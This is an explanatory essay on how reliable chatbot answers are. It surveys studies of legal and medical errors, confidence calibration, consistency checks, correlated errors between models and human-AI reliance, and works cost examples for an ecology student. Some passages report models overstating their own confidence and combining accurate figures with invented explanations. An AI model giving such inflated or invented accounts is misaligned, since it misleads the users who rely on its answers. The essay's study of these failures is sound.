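Most people who ask a chatbot a legal question are not lawyers, and the errors they meet tend to overstate what the law guarantees, requires or forbids. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots about travellers' rights, Copilot wrongly replied that a passenger whose flight is cancelled or delayed is always entitled to a full refund. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen countries, although it is mandatory only for people travelling on a visa, which British residents don't need. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity told a Czech broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it, and Gemini described a British ban on selling disposable vapes as a ban on buying them.

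Each of these answers presented a limited or uncertain rule as a simple one. Such a wrong answer is easier to follow than the right one, so readers are unlikely to suspect it. The passenger would learn of the mistake when the airline refused to pay.

These examples don't show how often such errors occur, and neither do reports of lawyers who submit invented cases to a court. Stanford HAI mentions a project from November 2026 that used documented AI hallucinations to calibrate detectors and to track the use of AI in the courts of four American states. Such a collection can show what the failures look like, but it can't give an error rate because nobody collects the filings in which every case was real.

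*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". In the review that Grawitch discussed, AI systems diagnosed patients about as well as doctors in training, but diagnosing a patient and answering a patient's question are different tasks. A diagnosis is a single conclusion that an examiner can mark right or wrong, whereas an answer to a patient can also fail by leaving out a warning or sounding too certain. There is also no baseline for the one-fifth figure, such as what a worried person would have found by searching the web.

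### Software, proofs and long tasks

A program can meet three standards. It can run without crashing, pass a set of automatic tests, and be good enough for a project's maintainers to merge it into the shared code. Maintainers also care whether they can understand the change, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it will cause trouble in a year, so some code will pass the tests and still be unfit to merge. The student's original script met only the first standard, because it ran without crashing but dropped some of her field sites.

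The METR trials measured how long programmers took, so they don't provide a merge rate. The student can't work one out from her log either. She finds out within minutes whether the site count is right, but she may not find out that a script is badly organised until someone else in her group tries to change it.

In mathematics, a computer can check an entire proof. A mathematician writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. As an example of what models can now do, Kelly and colleagues cite the Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude in November 2026.

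Nobody needs to know Claude's error rate to believe that result. The checker rejects failed proofs, so a proof it accepts is equally sound whether it was the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. For the same reason, the result is little evidence of how often Claude is right when it explains statistics to an ecologist in ordinary English. A flawless proof may also pass the checker but establish a slightly different statement from the one its author intended. Many experts will read the statement closely if it is a famous conjecture, but perhaps only the user will if it belongs to a private calculation.

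Long tasks combine many steps, and nobody checks most of them along the way. Even so, according to figures that Mineault and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Mythos has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours. But The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% on a broader test, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave them work from more than 50 industries. The report dates from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6. The two sets of tasks differ too much to convert one result into the other.

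Rojas points out that small error rates add up when a model works through many steps. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time has an even chance of finishing 17 steps, and one that is right 98% of the time has an even chance of finishing 34. Actual results can be better or worse than this. An agent can notice a mistake and repair it. And if errors cluster as they did in Humanity's First Exam, one 30-step routine may run for months without trouble while another fails every few days at the same point. Users should therefore look at where failed runs went wrong as well as how many failed.

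### The results side by side

| Kind of task | Test | Result | Typical error | Would a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Humanity's First Exam, November 2026 | Top five models right on 96–98% of single tries; best model right every time on 92.4% of families | Misjudged position or miscount in a picture | Yes, by looking |
| Details from the day's news | Six chatbots, February 2026 | 69–96% right, with options to choose from | Answer from the wrong source | Rarely |
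| The same, with a false detail in the question | Four chatbots, 2026 | 19–70% right | False detail accepted | Rarely |
| Explaining the news | Broadcasters' study, May–June 2025 | Significant problem in 45% of answers | Missing or wrong source, outdated fact | Sometimes |
| Quoting a source | Broadcasters' study, May–June 2025 | Significant problem in 12% of answers with quotations | Altered or invented words | Only by opening the source |
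| Summarising a supplied document | – | – | – | – |
| British public information | 22-question benchmark, 2026 | Mostly accurate | Old rule, or one nation's rule given for all | Rarely |
| Consumer rights | Travel questions | – | Rule without its exceptions | Rarely |
| Professional legal work | – | – | Invented cases | By looking up the case |
| Medical questions | Five chatbots, reported June 2026 | A fifth of answers "highly problematic" | – | – |
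| Code fit to merge | – | – | – | – |
| Computer-checked proofs | Generalised Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Proof correct; share of failed attempts – | Failed step | The checker rejects it |
| Work from many industries | Berkeley study, July 2026 | Below 25% | – | – |

Three rows have no test: summarising a supplied document, professional legal work, and code fit to merge. These are among the most common professional uses of language models, so the student shouldn't take the filled rows as typical of the rest. Two more rows have examples but no error rate. The rows for medicine and the Berkeley study have a rate but no typical error, which makes it hard to know what to look out for. Where there is a blank, she should start from her pooled estimate for similar tasks and do some checking of her own, rather than assume that a model does badly.

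### Are checkable tasks the reliable ones?

The strongest result in the table comes from mathematics, where a program can check every line, and some of the weakest come from explanation and open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect this gap, because when a program can mark the answers, developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it only for being right. This is harder to do for advice or historical judgement.

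But part of the gap might come from how the answers were marked. A program that compares an answer with a key can find only one fault, while a journalist who reads the whole answer can find several. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of five criteria, independently. It will fail on at least one of them 41% of the time, though it is 90% reliable on each one. Something like this must contribute to the gap between the broadcasters' 45% and the much lower error rates in the multiple-choice news test.

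Comparisons within a single test are more informative because the graders and methods stay the same. The broadcasters listed the questions that most and least often led to significant problems, not counting problems with sources. Answers to simple factual questions did well. Asking how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup led to problems in 9% of answers, and asking where Elon Musk was born did so in 14%, compared with 40% for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. This only partly supports the chasm, because an answer about the World Cup contains little opinion that could be confused with fact. One of the worst questions, at 47%, was how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. Anyone could compare the answer with an official count, but that count had kept changing.

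The other tests show the same pattern. All the questions in Humanity's First Exam have definite answers, yet the models did much worse with pictures than with text. In the news test, one false detail in the question cut GPT-5's score to 19%, although the researchers marked the answers the same way. Removing the answer options lowered scores by more than ten points, even though the facts were the same. Even a definite answer key can be too narrow. The chatbot that gave 10% for the share of Indian sailors had accurately reported its source's figure, but was marked wrong because the BBC's article had a different one.

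So the published results suggest that models do well on stable, text-based questions with definite answers and plenty of training material. They don't establish the broader claim that models are more reliable wherever answers can be checked. To separate real ability from easy marking, researchers would need to grade the same work both automatically and by human judgment. Software is the obvious place to do this, because they can run the same changes through automatic tests and then send them to the maintainers. If the maintainers found nearly all the changes that passed the tests fit to merge, the high scores would reflect real ability, but a large gap would mean that the tests had overstated it.

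For a user, it matters more *who* can check the answer, and when. The researchers who wrote the news questions could check answers against the article, but someone asking about the earthquake has no answer key. By contrast, Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone relies on it, and a person can recount the coffee mugs in a few seconds. When mistakes are this easy to catch, even a mediocre model can be useful, because its failed attempts do little harm.

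The student's conversion of marsh coordinates is closer to the proof than to the earthquake, because she can check it by plotting the converted points on a map. A large error, such as a marsh plotted in the North Sea, will be obvious. A smaller one, such as every point shifted a hundred metres east, could leave the marshes looking about right, so she should also compare two or three points with positions she has measured herself.

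## Judging a single confident answer

If the chatbot has been right on about 80% of the ecology student's factual questions, then 80% is a sensible starting estimate for its next answer. A feature of that answer can justify raising or lowering the estimate only if right and wrong answers have that feature at different rates. The invented finding about wading birds included an exact figure, 31%. Genuine findings usually include exact figures too, so the figure gave her almost no reason to change her estimate, though readers often give weight to such features.

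### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 assigned to the option it chose. For short trivia questions, it was the probability that a small version of GPT-4o assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. 122 people read the answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the internal probabilities.

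The table shows how well each kind of confidence matched the facts. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. For AUROC, higher is better and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Measure | Internal probability | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
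| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers who saw ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

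Another 179 people read explanations of three lengths, from about 9 words ("I am sure that the answer is [A]") to about 100. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors: the average AUROC was 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the shortest. The student should therefore ignore an explanation's length when judging whether the answer is correct.

These explanations also varied in how sure they sounded. To test the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") fitted the model's internal probability. The last column of the table shows the results. With matched wording, the calibration gap between readers and model narrowed by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o, readers were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.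 The gap in AUROC narrowed by 35% to 65%.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.65, still better than 0.59. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so readers had more room to be overconfident than in ordinary use. Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because those who recognised a doubtful answer rarely knew a better one. Someone who can look up the answer would benefit more.

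### When a model's stated confidence is worth using

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models this in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these estimates with the real probabilities from American life tables. The models were 34.2% confident of being within one year, but the real probability was 9.6%. They were 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, and the real probability was 92.0%.

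People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This happens whenever confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models overstated their accuracy more on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model went from 11 percentage points too confident to 37, and the Claude model from slightly underconfident to 20 points too confident. So if the chatbot says it is 90% sure on a kind of task it gets right half the time, the student should keep her estimate much closer to 50%.

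Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, gave much more accurate confidence estimates on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were 53.5% confident on average and right 54.2% of the time, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probabilities. The six chat models were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.48. But difficulty is unusually easy to recognise in LifeEval, since a one-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. It is harder to tell from a question about an obscure bird paper how little the model's training data covered that paper.

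Some models' stated confidence is much more informative than others'. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated Brier scores, for which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, did worst, with 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence each time.

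Models that report the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had several models read values from charts in a small test for the company Toryx. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported an average of only 89% and was right 97% of the time.

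A model's stated confidence is therefore worth using if it has been higher for right answers than for wrong ones on the same kind of task. The student can check this by adding a column for it to her log. Suppose the chatbot claims at least 95% confidence in 30 of 40 answers and gets 27 of those right, but only five of the other ten. She can then read "95% or more" as about 90% and anything lower as about 50%. If it claims 95% for nearly everything, she should ignore the number.

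She has particular reason to test this in her own field. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects and that people may trust a precise number too much. Words such as "unlikely" are no safer than numbers, because models attach higher probabilities to them than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). When a chatbot calls a problem "unlikely", the risk it means may be greater than the reader thinks.

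### Flawed reasoning and a friendly tone

Reading the model's reasoning carefully is a limited test of its answer, because people miss many of the flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind the judgement. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

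| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 16% |
| Contradiction added | 69% |
| Detail invented | 66% |
| Step missing | 39% |

Participants who noticed a flaw rated their trust in the system at an average of 2.0 out of 7. Those who missed it averaged 3.1, about the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.2). A reader's continued trust after reading an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is sound. These ratings don't prove that noticing the flaw lowered trust, since people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for flaws.

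Confident wording made flaws harder to find. When the reasoning was hedged, 50% of participants reported an error, compared with 41% when it was confident, though trust hardly changed. Detection rates could be quite different for a statistical argument, because moral judgements have no agreed answer and some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

A friendly manner can have a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people each ask one question of a health chatbot that always gave false information. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. McVerry's Penn State report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

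Some participants also saw a warning icon, a verification button they had to click, or an optional one. Only those who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less, and nearly half of those who had the option verified the answer. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the buttons helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them doubt every answer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer itself, and some always checked while others never did.

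### Asking again

Testing an answer is usually more informative than rereading it. The easiest test is to ask the same question in a fresh session. In the old session, the model continues from text that includes its first answer, which makes it more likely to repeat that answer.

The question should be worded neutrally. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI systems accepted misinformation more readily when a question assumed it was true. "What did this paper find about grazing?" is therefore better than "Why did grazing reduce breeding success?"

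Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from a matching answer. Suppose the student's estimate is 80%, and assume that a second run repeats a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. The first answer has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of being right and repeated, and a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 chance of being wrong and repeated. If the two runs agree, the probability that the answer is right rises to

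0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88.

If the answers disagree, the probability that the first answer is right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. These results depend heavily on how often wrong answers repeat.

| Wrong answers that a second run repeats | Estimate if the runs agree | Estimate if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, asking again is useless, because wrong answers repeat as often as right ones.

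*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement between a model's runs predicts a correct answer on difficult four-option science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its runs agreed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 63% and 80%. If agreement were equally informative for the student's questions, it would raise an 80% estimate to 82% with GPT-4.1 and to 90% with Sonnet. These estimates are rough, since Sonnet answered only 48 questions. Ding also suspects that some official answers are wrong, which would make agreement look less informative than it is.

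Repeating a question won't reveal errors that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked open models the same questions 16 times. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed the same. A consistency-based method was good at detecting errors that varied, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On errors that stayed the same, it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more prone to mistakes confirmed by clinicians.

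Changing the question slightly can expose some errors that exact repetition misses. If the question has options, the student can reorder them. When Ding did this, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer for only 35% of questions. She can also ask about the opposite claim in a separate session. If the chatbot agrees both that grazing raises breeding success and that grazing lowers it, at least one answer is wrong.

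Asking a model about the opposite claim won't reveal an error if the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined false claims that two models had both accepted. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that both models also accepted the opposite claim in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test. Asking about the opposite claim would have missed the errors in the remaining cases.

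### Opening the source

Next, the student can open the source of each claim, as Illingworth does. Sánchez calls the link between a statement and its source file a receipt, and describes a case in which Fable 5 combined accurate figures with an invented explanation. Someone who checked only the figures would have accepted the explanation too.

A quotation can show that a document supports a claim, but not that it is the right document. Sánchez gave six leading models financial questions, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant ones added. Accuracy fell for all six, and Fable 5's fell from 89% to 78%. The test doesn't show how many of the extra errors came from choosing the wrong file, but a model asked about a fund's rules on a given date could answer incorrectly by quoting the previous year's rules word for word.

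For an important claim, the student should also search for contrary evidence, because opening the source won't reveal a second paper that found the opposite. But searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who used web search were no more accurate than those who didn't, perhaps because they used it for the questions they found hardest.

### Testing a consequence

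A false claim often implies something else that is easy to check. If breeding success fell by 31% on grazed plots, the study must have included grazed plots, so searching the paper for "graz" would have exposed the invention in seconds. To test a recommended statistical method, the student can simulate 1,000 sets of data for two marshes that don't really differ. At the usual 5% threshold, a suitable method should report a difference in about 50 of them. If it reports a difference in 300 of them, she shouldn't use it.

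Failing a test like this can prove an answer wrong, but passing is strong evidence that it is right only if few wrong answers would pass. If right answers always pass and wrong ones pass 30% of the time, a pass raises an estimated 80% chance that the answer is right to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%. The test misses any error that doesn't change the result it checks. A script that reads 3 April as 4 March can still produce the right number of field sites, so the student needs a separate test for the dates.

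### Asking another model

A second model may not repeat the first one's habitual errors, but different models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

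Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure. When one model made the same error on every run, a larger model from another company also made that error consistently in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the 87%, which counts only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% includes those the second model got right. The student needs to know how often a second model would repeat the first model's answer across all the cases in which that answer is wrong. If the second model is also wrong in half of those cases, and gives the same wrong answer in 70% of that half, it will repeat the error 35% of the time. If it also repeats right answers 85% of the time, agreement raises an estimated 80% chance that the first answer is right to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.07), or 91%.

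It is tempting to choose a second model from a different company, but accuracy may matter more. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both accept it is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from models' internal signals, the average correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. At those correlations, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, the chance that both accept a given false claim is 9.8% when they come from the same family and 8.2% when they come from different families. Using a second model from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the chance to 6.3%. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so some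 of the benefit of a more accurate second model may disappear.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, and another system is probably less likely to make those mistakes than ones a chatbot makes on its own.

A second model can also review the first one's reasoning, though it will probably miss the same kind of flaw that people miss. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the sound explanations. The student can use such a prompt to find things to check, but not to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

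### Asking an expert

An expert in the field is usually the most expensive check, so whether to consult one depends on the consequences of a mistake. The student should ask her question before showing the expert the chatbot's answer, so that a fluent explanation doesn't influence the reply. An expert who works through the problem independently can catch errors that models share, and may mention something the student didn't know to ask about.

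Experts make mistakes too. Ding found a question on which four models from two companies gave the same answer, but the answer key, written by experts, had a different one. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. An expert may also have learned an outdated rule from the same textbooks the models trained on.

Nor can an expert make up for details that the student leaves out, such as her nested plots.

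## Deciding whether to rely, check or decline

An answer with a 90% chance of being right is good enough for a note in a field diary but may be too risky for a permit application. The ecology student also needs to consider how much harm an error would do, and how long it would take to check the answer or manage without it.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose she has estimated the chance *p* that an answer is right. She can accept the answer, check it, or decline it and do the work herself. Acting on an error costs her *L*. A check costs *C* and catches a share *s* of errors. Doing the work herself costs *D*, and she gets it wrong with probability *e*. Her expected costs are then

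accepting: (1 − *p*)*L*,

checking: *C* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*L*,

doing it herself: *D* + *eL*.

She needs to measure all the downsides in the same unit, and minutes will work. She can convert an error into minutes by asking how much of her time she would give up to avoid it.

Suppose a student's chatbot gives the right scientific name for a marsh plant 90% of the time, and a quick look in a plant guide catches 80% of its errors. A wrong name in her diary would cause 5 minutes of confusion, but on a permit application it would waste 100 minutes because the office would return the form. The chatbot correctly reports only 40% of findings from papers published before 1980, and a glance at the abstract catches half the errors. A false finding in her thesis would also waste 100 minutes. In every case, a check takes 2 minutes, while she needs 8 minutes to do the work herself and gets it wrong 5%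 of the time.

| Task | *p* | *s* | *L* | Accept | Check | Do it herself | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant name, diary | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.25 | Accept |
| Plant name, permit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 13 | Check |
| Finding of an old paper | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 32 | 13 | Do it herself |

Checking is better than accepting when *s*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *C*. For the plant names, this is true whenever an error would lose her more than 25 minutes. Checking is also better for an old paper, but it still leaves a 30% chance of a false finding, so she should read the paper.

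These formulas leave out the time it takes to fix an error that a check has found. This hardly matters for the permit, because she would have to find the name herself only 8% of the time, which adds about a minute. It can matter a lot when the model is often wrong. If a better check caught 90% of the errors about old papers, the formula would give 8 minutes for checking, compared with 13 for reading the paper. But she would find an error 54% of the time and then have to read the paper anyway, which raises the average for checking to about 15 minutes.

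People already make a rough version of this comparison. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report that people over-rely less when a right answer matters a lot to them, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the tone of a tweet. People also defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. That makes sense if checking would be more trouble than the error, but being hard to check doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

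### When an error would be extremely costly

Each expected loss is linear in *p*, so it depends only on the average estimate of *p*. For small decisions, the student can ignore the uncertainty around that estimate. When losses are extreme, the best choice can change with a difference of a few percentage points, which is too small to detect from a short log.

Suppose the chatbot has correctly answered all 30 questions she has checked about how much herbicide to use on an invasive grass. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as about 10%. A mistake could poison part of the marsh, which she considers as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. A check again takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Working out the dose herself from the label takes 8 minutes, and she gets it wrong 1% of the time.

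| Chatbot's error rate | Accept | Check | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 22 | 108 |
| 3% | 300 | 62 | 108 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 202 | 108 |

If a mistake lost her only 5 minutes, accepting would take the least time in every row. Here the best choice changes from checking to doing the task herself once the error rate passes about 5%. Starting from one imagined success and one failure, she would estimate the rate at 3%, which favours checking. But there would be an 18% chance that the true rate was high enough to make doing it herself the better choice.

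The average loss is a good guide for decisions she will make many times, because good and bad results even out. She can't count on that if a loss would be permanent, so she has reason to plan for an error rate worse than her best estimate.

A few extra minutes hardly matter when the dose has to be right, so she can also work it out herself and compare her answer with the chatbot's. If she is wrong 1% of the time and the chatbot 3%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. A misprinted label could mislead them both, which would raise the risk.

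### Why one record can justify different choices

A botanist, the student and a volunteer might all need a plant name for the same permit and agree that the chatbot is right 90% of the time. The botanist can name the plant in a minute and is wrong 1% of the time. The volunteer would take half an hour, be wrong 30% of the time, and catch at most a tenth of the chatbot's errors using the plant guide.

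| Person | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 10 | 4 | 2 | Do it alone |
| Student | 10 | 4 | 13 | Check |
| Volunteer | 10 | 11 | 60 | Accept |

If the botanist and the volunteer argued about whether to "trust the chatbot", they would be disagreeing about their own skills. The volunteer could do better still by asking the botanist to check the name. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people deciding whether to let the AI answer relied more on their beliefs about its accuracy than on their confidence in themselves. Both should count, because the botanist and the volunteer differ only in what they can do without the chatbot.

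The loss may also fall on someone else. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. A company that offers a chatbot to customers should therefore include those customers' losses in *L*, even if its own staff would have spotted the error.

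### Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice separately

Someone who always follows a chatbot never rejects a right answer, and someone who always ignores it never accepts a wrong one. To tell good judgement from either habit, researchers need two scores. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair that many later experiments use. Each participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The scores are

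relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right,

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong.

Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the person's final answer. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older method that includes these cases. Under that method, a person who reaches a wrong answer alone and then sees the AI give the same answer counts as over-relying on the AI.

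Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and kept their own right answers 72% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, participants switched to right advice 39% of the time. They kept their own right answers 69% of the time, a fall small enough to be due to chance. The main problem in this experiment was under-reliance, which counting only how often people followed wrong advice would not have shown.

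The student could calculate both scores from her log if she wrote down her own answer before asking. Suppose she and the chatbot disagree on 14 questions. The chatbot is right on 10 of them, and she switches on 8 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She is right on the other 4 but keeps her answer on only one, so her relative self-reliance is 25%. She ends up with 9 right answers, one fewer than if she had followed the chatbot every time.

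It gets harder to improve on a model as the model gets better. Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a model on 90, with independent errors. On average, the model will be right and the person wrong on 36 questions, and the reverse will be true on only 6. If she correctly overrules the model on all 6 but also wrongly overrules it on more than 6 of the 36, she will still do worse than the model alone.

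### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

This arithmetic may help explain a discouraging result from experiments done before most people used chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

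People working with an AI did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to override the AI.

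The pattern has continued with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure comes from just 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied too much between experiments for either average to predict the result on a particular task.

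In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Wrong advice can make experts perform worse than usual. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

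Conversing with a model may work better than accepting or rejecting its finished answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% alone but still raised accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the models could not solve by themselves.

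For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed older experiments in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations. The advice helped only when it was right, and on every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. The two datasets used different questions, so conversation may not be the only reason the results differ. Conversation could plausibly help, though, because it lets a person supply a missing detail or ask about a doubtful step instead of having to judge the whole answer.

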